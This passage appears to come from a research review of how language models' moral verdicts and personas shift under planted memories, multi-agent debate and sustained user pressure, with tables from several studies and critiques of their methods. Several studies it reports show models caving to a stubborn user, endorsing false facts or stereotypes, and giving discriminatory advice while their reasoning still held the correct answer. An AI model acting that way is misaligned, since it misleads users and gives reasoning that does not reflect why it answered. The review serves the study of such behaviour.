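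The newer models are much less influenced by a supposed past answer, but they aren't harder to steer in general. GPT-5.4 ignored most false memories but still adopted 85% of the positions it was told to consider. It may have treated the instruction to consider a position as a request to choose it, since the instruction mentioned no other. A persona is also an instruction, so a model that is hard to mislead about its own past could still follow an assigned character closely.

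Nikeghbal and colleagues independently tested the effect of attribution, again with factual questions. They told the models that the argument for the wrong option was their own reasoning from an earlier session. All seven models flipped more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 64.3% to 83.0%, while Gemma-4-26B's hardly changed. The models had just given the correct answer in the same conversation, so the claim about an earlier session made them more likely to abandon an answer they had actually written.

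### Do models defend a planted answer?

Wang and Koch then challenged the planted positions. In the trials where a model had committed to one, they sent the dilemma again with an argument for the model's original answer and counted how often the model still favored the planted position. GPT-4o did so in 26% of these trials, GPT-5.4 in 27%, Qwen-3.7-Max in 28%, GPT-5.4-mini in 29%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31%, Phi-4 in 42%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Qwen-2.5 in 86%. Wang and Koch conclude that models, much like people, defend such a position simply because they committed to it a round earlier.

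The design doesn't support that conclusion. The challenge was a separate request that repeated the planted line but left out the model's first reply and its justification. A model keeps nothing between requests, so its earlier commitment couldn't have influenced the second answer. The surviving preference must come from the contents of the second request, including the statement that the previous answer was 3, or from random variation. Selection probably contributes too, because Wang and Koch looked only at trials in which the model had already chosen the planted position once, and these would tend to be dilemmas where that position was fairly attractive to begin with.

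They also found that the original framing no longer mattered at this stage. For GPT-4o, between 23% and 32% of planted positions survived, whether they were presented as a memory, an instruction or a suggestion. Wang and Koch infer that adopting a position and keeping it are separate processes. But they describe the second request inconsistently. According to the main text, it repeated the framing from the first, while according to the appendix, it was identical in all conditions. If the appendix is right, similar survival rates would be expected.

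To test whether keeping an answer visible matters, Kumaran and colleagues either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". When given opposing advice, Gemma changed 39.2% of its answers if they were visible and 85.0% if they were hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when the answers were visible.

Simple copying doesn't explain why a model is more likely to keep an answer it can see. In a task where Gemma only had to pick the even number, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and it corrected the mistake in 74.5% of cases. The advantage of a visible answer was also much smaller when they attributed that answer to another model. A model therefore seems more likely to keep a verdict when the history contains it and labels it as the model's own. It may be less likely to correct a planted moral verdict than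 a planted arithmetic error, because it has no certain answer to check the verdict against.

In an ordinary conversation, the model's real replies are always in the history, so a user would see much the same stability whatever its cause. The cause matters for a study of personas because the administrator's early verdicts could keep later ones strict even after the persona instruction has lost influence. Researchers could test this by challenging the model once with its earlier verdict in the history and once with that verdict removed.

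### One opponent or three

The third study put the model in a group discussion. The model rated a dilemma with a short justification, read three replies from other copies of itself, and rated the dilemma again. Each reply argued for an assigned position, either on the model's side or against it. The study left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of the cost. The table shows how often the probability of the model's first rating ended up below 50%, which Wang and Koch call conformity.

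| Model | 3 supporters | 2 supporters, 1 opponent | 1 supporter, 2 opponents | 3 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 10% | 3% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 9% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 20% | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 35% | 66% | 85% | 93% |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 gave way more with each additional opponent. The other five models mostly kept their first rating when two of the three other participants opposed them, but gave way much more often when all three did. Wang and Koch compare this to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s and to later work in which a single ally helped people resist a group.

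Four models kept their first rating more often with one ally and two opponents than with three allies. The way conformity was measured could explain this more simply than increased resistance under pressure. Supporters could argue for a more extreme position on the model's own side. If three of them move the model from 5 to 7, its probability of answering 5 falls below 50%, and the trial counts as conformity even though nobody disagreed.

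Three opponents also give three arguments, so the study can't separate the effect of being outnumbered from the effect of the arguments. A condition in which the other speakers state only their ratings would help. The weaker group had only two models, so the sharp contrast between the two groups could reflect the models' age as well as their ability.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models debated everyday dilemmas in pairs, without assigned positions. Here too, some models revised their first verdicts much more often than others.

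### A prediction for personas with distant positions

If the distance effect carries over to personas, a persona that moves a verdict away from the challenger's position should also make that verdict harder to change. Suppose GPT-5.4 rates a case 5 as the default assistant and 7 as the hospital administrator, and a user argues for 3. At the rates Wang and Koch measured, the default would move 47% of its two-point gap, to about 4.1, and the administrator would move 13% of its four-point gap, to about 6.5. The persona effect would grow from 2 points to 2.4, even though the persona instruction had not become stronger.

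No result reported here tests this prediction. Wang and Koch studied models without a persona, and the distances in their study came from differences between dilemmas. A rating of 7 that a model gives only because of its instructions might be easier to shift than a 7 it would have given anyway. The prediction also wouldn't apply to every model, since DeepSeek-V3.2 covered a larger share of the gap when the argument was far from its own rating, and Qwen-2.5 covered about the same share at any distance.

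Personas tend to fade towards the default assistant, which suggests the opposite outcome. A user who argues for 3 pushes the administrator in the same direction as that fading, so the administrator might fall from 7 to 5 more easily than the default falls from 5 to 3. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by having users argue from both sides. The user who argues for 3 should move the administrator's rating least if distance protects it, and most if the pull of the default matters more.

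## How moral positions move over many rounds of argument

Testing a model with one objection doesn't show whether it would still hold its position after ten. Jiayi Geng, Howard Chen and colleagues tested longer arguments in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They had two models without personas discuss a question for up to ten rounds, and asked each model for its position before and after.

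GPT-5 appears to have argued with Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek V3.1. Each pair discussed each of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries three times. In one dilemma, city officials have to decide whether to let artists hold a loud protest performance in a public square without all the necessary permits. The safety queries were requests that one model in the pair would answer and the other would refuse.

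In the debates, each model argued for its own side. In the persuasion tests, only one model tried to change the other's position, using one of five techniques: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the opinions of respected figures.

Geng and colleagues measured a model's position in three ways. The model chose between two opposing statements, rated its agreement from 0 to 100, and acted in a scenario. In some scenarios, it played a role, such as a city official writing a decision about the performance, and GPT-5-mini judged which statement the decision supported. In others, it chose among software tools, but the published example of these is about immigration, not a moral dilemma.

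The table shows how often a model's position had changed by the end.

| Model | Stated choice, after debate | Stated choice, after factual persuasion | Behaviour, after debate | Behaviour, after factual persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |

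All five persuasion techniques changed GPT-5's stated choices more often than debate did. Claude Sonnet 4's stated choices changed most often after appeals to empathy (29.3%) and least often after appeals to respected figures (15.1%). The technique used made no detectable difference to how these two models behaved (p = 0.98).

Claude's behaviour changed about as often as GPT-5's, although its stated choices changed less than half as often. A model's choices between two statements may therefore make it seem firmer than it is when deciding what to do. But the behaviour measure is probably noisier, because the question about the performance offered three options (allow it, scale it down or stop it) and GPT-5-mini had to assign every answer to one of two statements. A small change in a compromise could count as a change of side.

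### How much of the change is moral, and how much is persuasion

Geng and colleagues combine the moral dilemmas with the safety queries, so their results don't show exactly how often GPT-5 changed a moral verdict. If there were equally many of each, GPT-5 must have changed at least 2 × 54.7 − 100 = 9.4% of its moral verdicts after debate and 45.4% after factual persuasion, even if it changed its position on every safety query. On the same assumption, Claude Sonnet 4 can't have changed more than about half of its moral verdicts in either condition.

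The safety queries may account for much of GPT-5's total. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused them, which made it more likely to convince its partner that the request could be harmful. In those cases, GPT-5 was becoming more cautious about a request rather than changing its mind about a dilemma. Claude may also have been more persuasive in general. The gap between 54.7% and 24.9% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 is easier to persuade.

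Nor did Geng and colleagues include a control in which the model answers the same question twice with no argument in between. This matters especially for the ratings from 0 to 100, which they convert into a shift away from the first answer:

shift = s × (final rating − first rating)

where s is +1 if the first rating was below 50 and −1 if it was above. Suppose a model has no settled view and answers 40 or 60 at random. After a first answer of 40, its next answer will average 50, a shift of +10. After a first answer of 60, the next will also average 50, and the formula again gives +10. This model would appear to move 10 points without hearing any argument. GPT-5's average shift of 29.2 points after debate is probably too large to explain in this way, but GPT-OSS-120B's 13.4 might not be.

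Other tests in the same study give a rough idea of the noise. When GPT-5 researched a political author on the web between two rounds of questions on political issues, 1.7% of its stated choices and 9.9% of its behaviour changed. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 10.6% and 14.9%. Repetition alone therefore seems to change few of GPT-5's stated political choices, though open moral dilemmas are probably less stable.

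Moral answers can also change with the chat format, even when nobody argues. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered moral questions about healthcare, either all in one chat or each in its own chat. The share of answers that chose between two patients at random was 83% in the single chat and 64% in separate chats. Most differences were smaller, and the largest average change in a rating was 0.39 points. A study of argument still needs to measure these differences, because its final question always comes after a conversation and its first one doesn't.

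### What other models add to a debate

In a discussion among several models, the order in which they answer can matter as much as what they say. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 quarrels from Reddit, choosing the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. Each model picked one of five verdicts, such as that the person who posted was at fault or that nobody was. The debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds.

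In one format, two models answered at the same time and saw each other's verdict only in the next round. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 3.1% of posts when debating Claude and on 0.6% when debating Gemini. Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% to 34.1% of posts and Gemini on 33.3% to 41.2%, depending on the opponent.

These rates understate how often Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts after disagreeing with another model, because they include all the posts on which the models agreed immediately. GPT-4.1 and Claude disagreed at first on 33.9% of posts. Claude changed its verdict on 83% of those, and GPT-4.1 on 9%. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 1%. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes are far more frequent than the noise they measured in their later work.

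When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of posts, compared with 66% when they answered at the same time. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed on only about 40%, so seeing GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to agree with it. Gemini, when it went second, agreed with either of the others about 90% of the time.

To separate these influences, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a regression for the probability of each verdict. It includes the model's general preference for that verdict, an effect for the post, and three effects of the debate so far. The table shows how much each of these three debate effects multiplies the odds of the model choosing a verdict.

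| Model | The model chose it in the last round | Each time another model chose it earlier in the same round | Each time it appeared in previous rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.5 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

GPT-4.1 tends to keep a verdict once it has given one, but before that, another model's verdict easily sways it. The first column probably overstates the effect of its past answers, because the regression has no term for how a model tends to judge a particular post. If GPT-4.1 reached the same verdict twice for the same reasons, that would also raise the number in that column.

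The instructions also had a large effect on how often GPT-4.1 changed its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's original prompt told the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch merely to reach a consensus. When they gave correctness and consensus equal importance, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Its final rate of agreement with Claude rose only from 90.6% to 93.8%. Because the models answered at the same time, they sometimes swapped positions.

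The models' reasons also became more alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30 to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, compared with 6 to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. Real persuasion could explain this, but a model that switched sides for some other reason could also have reused its opponent's arguments to justify its new verdict.

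A group's moral judgments can shift even when no member starts out as an opponent. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss classic dilemmas for six rounds and try to reach a shared judgment. Each copy then reflected privately and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. For comparison, single copies rated the dilemmas without discussion.

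The groups were more willing to harm one person to help several. In personal dilemmas, where someone does the harm directly, for example by pushing a person to their death to save five, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. It had no significant effect in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch. Groups of three didn't differ significantly from pairs. The increase appeared in all six models: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1. It was largest in Gemma, and in GPT-4.1 it was significant only for groups of three. An increase like this wouldn't show up in the persona effect E(t) if it raised the persona's and the default assistant's ratings equally.

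The single copies didn't get six rounds to reconsider, so longer reflection rather than group influence might explain part of the increase. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the cause differs from model to model, but their evidence is hard to interpret because they write that groups became more impartial between people, while most of their estimates for individual models have the opposite sign.

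*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared groups of Qwen3.5-9B agents that debated with agents that answered over several rounds without communicating. On moral trade-offs, debate raised the rate of unanimity by 37 percentage points, but it didn't make the agents change their minds more often. On moral and public-policy questions, their private answers, measured separately from what they wrote to the group, changed up to 19 points less often in a debate than without communication. At least in this small model, debate mainly affected which answer the agents ended up with, and many answers would have changed without it.

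The timing of the changes also casts doubt on the reasons that models give. About three quarters of the changes that debate caused on moral trade-offs were already settled once the agent had read the other messages, before it began to write. In those cases, its written argument justified a change that had already happened.

### A user who never concedes

In all of these debates, the other side could also change its mind. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models for up to 25 turns against a user who never changed position. Claude Sonnet 5 played this user, a person with a mistaken belief. At each turn, it read the tested model's latest reply, picked one of 24 tactics, such as citing common knowledge or expressing hurt feelings, and wrote a new one-sentence challenge.

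Claude Sonnet 5 also scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 (explicitly rejects the user's belief) to 0 (asserts the belief as a general truth). A score of 0 counted as a collapse and ended the conversation. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 88% of a sample of 100 replies, half of which Claude had scored as collapses.

One set contained 100 questions that assume something false, for example that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The other contained 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype about a group of people. Neither set contained open moral dilemmas. The stereotype questions are closer to moral judgment, but the right answer never endorses the stereotype, so a collapse on them is never a justified change of position.

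The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model had collapsed by a given turn.

| Model and question type | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotypes | 0 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stereotypes | 9 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, stereotypes | 30 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stereotypes | 41 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 62 |
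| GPT-5.6 Terra, false facts | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, false facts | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, false facts | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, false facts | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8% of questions that a model got wrong in its first answer. Every model resisted pressure better on stereotypes than on false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because companies train their models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't train them to defend a fact against a stubborn user. If so, models may hold their positions less well on open dilemmas than on stereotypes, because safety training doesn't teach them a particular verdict to defend.

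GPT-5.6 Terra would have looked immune to pressure on stereotypes in a five-turn test. The kind of pressure matters as well as its length. On false facts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 20% of conversations when the four follow-up messages were written in advance, and in 50% when the simulated user responded to what the model had said.

Models' scores also dropped in conversations that did not end in collapse. Tang and colleagues recorded when a score stayed at 1 or below for two turns in a row, or fell by at least two points within a short stretch. On stereotypes, this happened to Claude Sonnet 5 in 80 of 100 conversations, although only 21 ended in collapse. Claude Sonnet 5's results need some caution because it also played the user and scored the replies.

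A model could also refuse to endorse a stereotype and still give advice based on it. In one conversation that didn't count as a collapse, a model told a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave discriminatory advice at least once in 41 of its 100 conversations about stereotypes, including 16 of the 38 in which it never collapsed. As with Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, a test of stated positions alone would not detect this advice.

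Emotional appeals had the largest effect. On stereotypes, the score dropped after 64% of messages in which the user said they felt hurt or dismissed, compared with 20% of messages that only repeated the disagreement and 17% of messages that used faulty logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already starting to give in. Even so, these results look more like sycophancy than persuasion, since hurt feelings are not evidence for a stereotype.

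The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Claude Fable 5 checked whether the correct position still appeared in the reasoning when the models gave in. On stereotypes, it did in 11 of 17 cases for Claude Sonnet 5, 46 of 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 54 of 62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of these cases, Gemini dismissed its own correction as "academic baggage" before giving in. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models chose to please the user. The reasoning shows that the correct answer was still available to them, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it answered as it did.

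### Early and late changes

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated choices changed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. The researchers suggest that longer conversations give a model more opportunities to adapt its actions. Another possible explanation is that each new argument in the history pushes the model's decision a little further, while the forced choice between two statements responds sooner. The pattern comes from only two models and two persuasion techniques, and the results combine moral dilemmas with safety queries. The shortest conversation had two rounds, so it isn't clear how much of the early change came from the first argument.

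The *SPINE* results show a similar slowdown in newer models. The percentages in the table can only go up, because a conversation ends when the model collapses. The share of remaining conversations that collapsed in each block of five turns is more informative. On stereotypes, Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed in 41% of conversations in the first block, 22% of the remaining ones in the second, and 5 to 7% in each block after that. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 30% to 23% and then to about 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 9% to about 1% in the last block. GPT-5.6 Terra had no collapses in the first block, 10% in the second, and 2 to 7% in the later ones.

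Most of the risk that a model would abandon its position came in the first ten turns, but the risk never disappeared. Models tend to give way first on the questions where they are weakest, so the questions that remain are the ones where they were always strong. This could explain the slowdown even if models don't become firmer as they keep resisting.

A curve can also flatten because a model's answers can't move any further in that direction. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 read political books, the effect of conservative books generally kept growing up to 80,000 tokens, while progressive books either had an effect early or had hardly any. The models already leaned progressive, so conservative books had more room to change their answers. Similarly, if a persona's rating starts at 7 on a seven-point scale, it can only move down.

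Researchers don't yet know what happens to a model's position after an argument ends. Geng and colleagues asked for the final position immediately, and Tang and colleagues stopped each conversation at the first collapse, so neither study could show whether the model would later return to its first view. Within a debate, a model can change its position and then change back, so *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) measures changes at each turn separately from the overall change between a model's first and last positions.

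There is direct evidence that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shift early on open moral dilemmas, although the safety queries make that evidence less clear. The later slowdown is better supported, but mainly by questions with a right answer. The late change in behaviour has the least support. If it is real, a hospital administrator persona could still rate the nurse's case at 6 after five rounds of argument but advise her to keep quiet after ten.

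## When the persona and the other speaker disagree

When models without personas argue, some of them change their verdicts within a few rounds. To see whether personas make a difference, Liu and colleagues gave one to each speaker in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* and had them argue about 131 quarrels from an online forum. This study is the closest direct evidence on what happens to a persona's moral verdict when it is challenged. Both speakers in a debate were the same model, which was GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA-4-Maverick or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

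Each persona combined an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a political ideology and a personality. The four ideologies paired left-wing or right-wing economics with libertarian or authoritarian views. Each personality was high or low in one of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and neutral in the other four. A persona might be a 40-year-old middle-class woman from France with libertarian-left views and high openness. Liu and colleagues drew 500 personas at random from the 10,800 possible combinations.

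Before any debate, each persona rated who was more to blame, from 1 (the author of the post) to 5 (the others). Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most. Personas with high openness or agreeableness were more lenient, and those with high conscientiousness were harsher. Age had a smaller effect in all four models. Gender and country had significant effects only in GPT-4o, and social class had no significant effect.

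In every model except Qwen3-235B-A22B, these differences were in how much the personas blamed the author, not in whom they blamed. In those three models, every group of personas averaged below the midpoint of 3, as did the default assistant. Individual personas still disagreed on individual cases, and the debates started from those disagreements.

### Up to five rounds between two personas

For each quarrel, Liu and colleagues randomly chose ten pairs of personas whose first ratings conflicted, which makes 1,310 debates in a full set. The two speakers took turns for up to five rounds. At each turn, the model received the other speaker's argument and the debate so far, wrote about 200 words of reasoning and gave a new rating. Liu and colleagues told the model that it could keep or change its rating and that "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency". A debate ended early if the two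 ratings matched.

The results rest on two measures:

consensus rate = debates that end in agreement / all debates

self-alignment rate = debates that end in agreement on the persona's own first rating / debates that end in agreement

Suppose a persona takes part in 100 debates. Sixty end in agreement, and in 24 of those both speakers finish on the rating the persona gave at the start. Its consensus rate is 60% and its self-alignment rate is 24/60, or 40%. In the other 36 agreements, the persona may have adopted its opponent's rating, or the two may have compromised, say by moving from 2 and 4 to 3. The 40 debates without agreement don't affect the self-alignment rate, even if the persona held its position in every one. A persona that rarely gives way can therefore have a low self-alignment rate.

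Libertarian personas reached agreement most often. Authoritarian personas, both left and right, agreed less often and more slowly. Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about which libertarian group did best. They report that libertarian-right personas reached high consensus without losing self-alignment, but elsewhere they call libertarian-left personas the most effective and especially self-aligned.

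Debates ended in consensus more often when the persona had high openness, high agreeableness or high conscientiousness. Personas with low openness, low agreeableness or low extraversion showed more self-alignment, meaning that when their debates ended in consensus, it was more often on the persona's own first rating.

Some of these personality results follow almost directly from the instructions. The low-agreeableness persona is an arrogant person who is "always trying to one-up everyone else", and the low-openness persona doesn't like to be challenged. The high-agreeableness persona always puts others first. A model that follows these descriptions will keep its position with the first two personas and give in with the third.

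The ideology labels contain no such hints about how to argue. One possible explanation is that libertarian-left personas are closer to the default assistant, so the model accepts their arguments more easily from either side of the debate. That would fit GPT-4o. Its default blamed the author less than any group of personas did, so the lenient libertarian left is nearest to it. The explanation doesn't fit LLaMA-4-Maverick, whose default was harsher than its personas, although Liu and colleagues describe the findings for the two models as consistent.

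Speaking order had no significant effect on the consensus rate in GPT-4o (p = 0.61) or LLaMA-4-Maverick (p = 0.70). It had a large effect in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, but in those the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving any of its own, whereas both personas here had already committed to a rating.

Liu and colleagues also found that models became more confident in their ratings. The typical probability of the chosen rating was between 0.70 and 0.83 at the start, depending on the group of personas, and at least 0.98 in every group by the end. Confidence rose whether or not the rating had changed, so the rise isn't a sign that a persona made the model keep its original rating. By the last turn, the transcript contained several earlier ratings and arguments, which may make the next digit easier to predict.

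### Did the characters fade while they argued?

Liu and colleagues had a judge model score how much each argument appealed to credibility, emotion and logic. They report that all three kinds of appeal generally weakened. The scores also allow a rough check on whether the personas were fading, because if they were, their styles of argument should have become more alike.

| Personas compared | Kind of appeal | Difference at first turn | Difference at last turn |
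|---|---|---|---|
| High and low agreeableness | Credibility | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| High and low agreeableness | Emotion | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| High and low conscientiousness | Credibility | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Libertarian left and authoritarian right | Emotion | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| High and low neuroticism | Emotion | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Four of these five differences grew. For instance, the agreeable personas kept up their appeals to credibility and emotion, while those of the disagreeable personas weakened. The personas could therefore still be told apart by how they argued after a few rounds, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues found personas fading over a much longer span of 102 turns. A persona that still argues in character may also have already changed its verdict.

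### Why agreement isn't the same as fading

Several features of the design make it hard to count each agreement as a loss of the persona effect, even though two characters who began with different verdicts ended with the same one.

The two personas in a debate start with different ratings, often on opposite sides of the scale, so a compromise will usually land near the middle. The default assistant's average rating is also near the middle, between 2.61 and 3.15 depending on the model. A persona that moves from 5 to 3 may be compromising with its opponent or reverting to the default assistant, and we can't tell which from these debates.

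Another is that Liu and colleagues debated only the pairs that disagreed. Some of those disagreements were probably random, and would have disappeared if the researchers had simply asked again, without any debate. The selection also gives more weight to some personas than to others. Personas with low agreeableness made up 13.0% of the pool of conflicting pairs and those with low extraversion 7.9%, although each is one of ten personality profiles. (Random differences in the sample of 500 may explain part of this.)

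Both speakers in each debate had personas, so a persona's success depended on whom it faced. If an authoritarian persona seldom reached agreement, either it or its opponents may have been stubborn. No debate paired a persona with the default assistant or gave the default assistant the same arguments that a persona heard. Without such a comparison, E(t) cannot be calculated for later turns.

A simple model shows why the comparison is needed. Suppose a challenge moves a verdict by a fixed share of the distance to the challenger's position:

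new verdict = v + k × (c − v)

Here v is the first verdict, c is the position the challenger argues for, and k is the share of the distance from v to c that the model moves. In the nurse's case, the hospital administrator starts at 6 and the default assistant at 4. If a user argues for 2 and k is 0.25 for both, the administrator moves to 5 and the default to 3.5. The persona effect shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, which is (1 − k) times its original size, even though the persona instruction is as strong as before. Wang and Koch's results suggest that k depends on distance in many models, which could make the effect shrink less or even grow.

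If a challenge instead moves both verdicts by the same amount, say one point, the administrator goes to 5, the default goes to 3, and the persona effect is still 2. So a change in E(t) after an argument depends partly on how models respond to arguments in general, and a researcher would have to work out that part before attributing the change to the persona.

### When the user's politics conflict with the persona's

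An experiment on political questions comes closer to separating a persona's influence from a user's. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 questions about United States policy, on topics such as minimum wages and paid family leave. They paired each question with a short news item containing evidence for both sides and had the model comment on the item. Three judge models scored the comment from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Two of the judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, were also among the models tested.

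The experiment varied whether the prompt described the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and whether it included the user's first-person opinion on the news. Thirteen models answered without a persona. Five of them also answered with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt. Some cases therefore paired a right-wing persona with a left-wing user, or the reverse.

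To compare the influences, Fu and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores each one explains:

η² = variation explained by one factor / total variation

| Model | Assigned persona | User's group | User's opinion | Persona and opinion in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.9% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
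| o4-mini | 11.2% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 11.2% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 0.6% |

The persona outweighed the user's stated opinion in all five models. It also outweighed the user's group in DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. In o4-mini the user's group had more effect than the persona, and in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B the two had nearly equal effects. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between the questions.

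These percentages describe all the answers together, not the outcome of each conflict. They also depend on the personas and opinions used, since more extreme personas or milder opinions from the other speaker would have raised the persona's share.

The last column of the table shows how much the persona's influence depended on what the user thought. The values are tiny, so the two influences roughly add up. The persona sets the starting point, and the user then moves the answer about as far as they would have without the persona. Fu and colleagues likewise found that the persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's signals moved a model. Under pressure from a left-wing user, a right-wing persona would end up to the right of the default assistant because it started further right, not because it resisted the user.

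The small values don't completely rule out shrinkage by a factor of (1 − k). If left-wing, right-wing and missing opinions were equally common, opinions that reduced the differences between personas by a quarter would produce a combined effect of only about 0.5% in DeepSeek-V3.1. The measured value of 0.2% is consistent with a reduction of up to about a sixth.

In the tests without a persona, the user's group and the user's opinion had quite separate effects. Kimi-K2.5's scores were 15.8 points apart for users from the most left-wing and right-wing groups, while Llama-3.3-70B's were only 4.6 apart. Llama-3.3-70B's scores differed by 10.3 points between stated left-wing and right-wing opinions, while Kimi-K2.5's moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to the user's group tended to respond less to the opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76).

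When a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. They followed the views expected of the group instead of the opinion the user had written. These figures are approximate because the three judges agreed less when the models were given both the user's group and an opinion, and the judges' average score correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings of 100 such answers.

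We can only infer how much of this applies to moral questions. Policy questions have moral content, so in the nurse's case too, the persona could set a starting point from which the user pulls the model. The effect sizes probably don't carry over, because a political label indicates which side to take on almost any policy question, while "a hospital administrator" or "a nurse" gives no such general guide to moral dilemmas. Users who tell a model about their job or religion might still pull its moral verdict towards the view it predicts they hold.

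The experiment also had only one turn, with the user's opinion given alongside the question, so the model never had to give up a verdict it had already stated. Each opinion argued from the evidence in the news item, so some of the change in the model's verdicts may have been a reasonable response to that argument. Fu and colleagues think a longer conversation could produce considerably more sycophancy.

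### Characters who are meant to agree

Some personas are supposed to yield in a disagreement. A model playing an accommodating mediator stays in character when it drops an opinion to keep the peace, but a test that measures only whether the model's moral judgments stay the same would count this as losing the persona.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether agreeable characters make a model agree with users more. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and ran them on 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model first rated every persona on 40 personality questionnaire items covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then answered 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and added a line such as "Don't you agree?". The topics included ethics, politics and personal choices.

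A program looked for keywords and scored each reply 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. In the table, r is the correlation between how agreeable a persona is and how much it agrees with users.

| Model | r | Default's average agreement | Personas' average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
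| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
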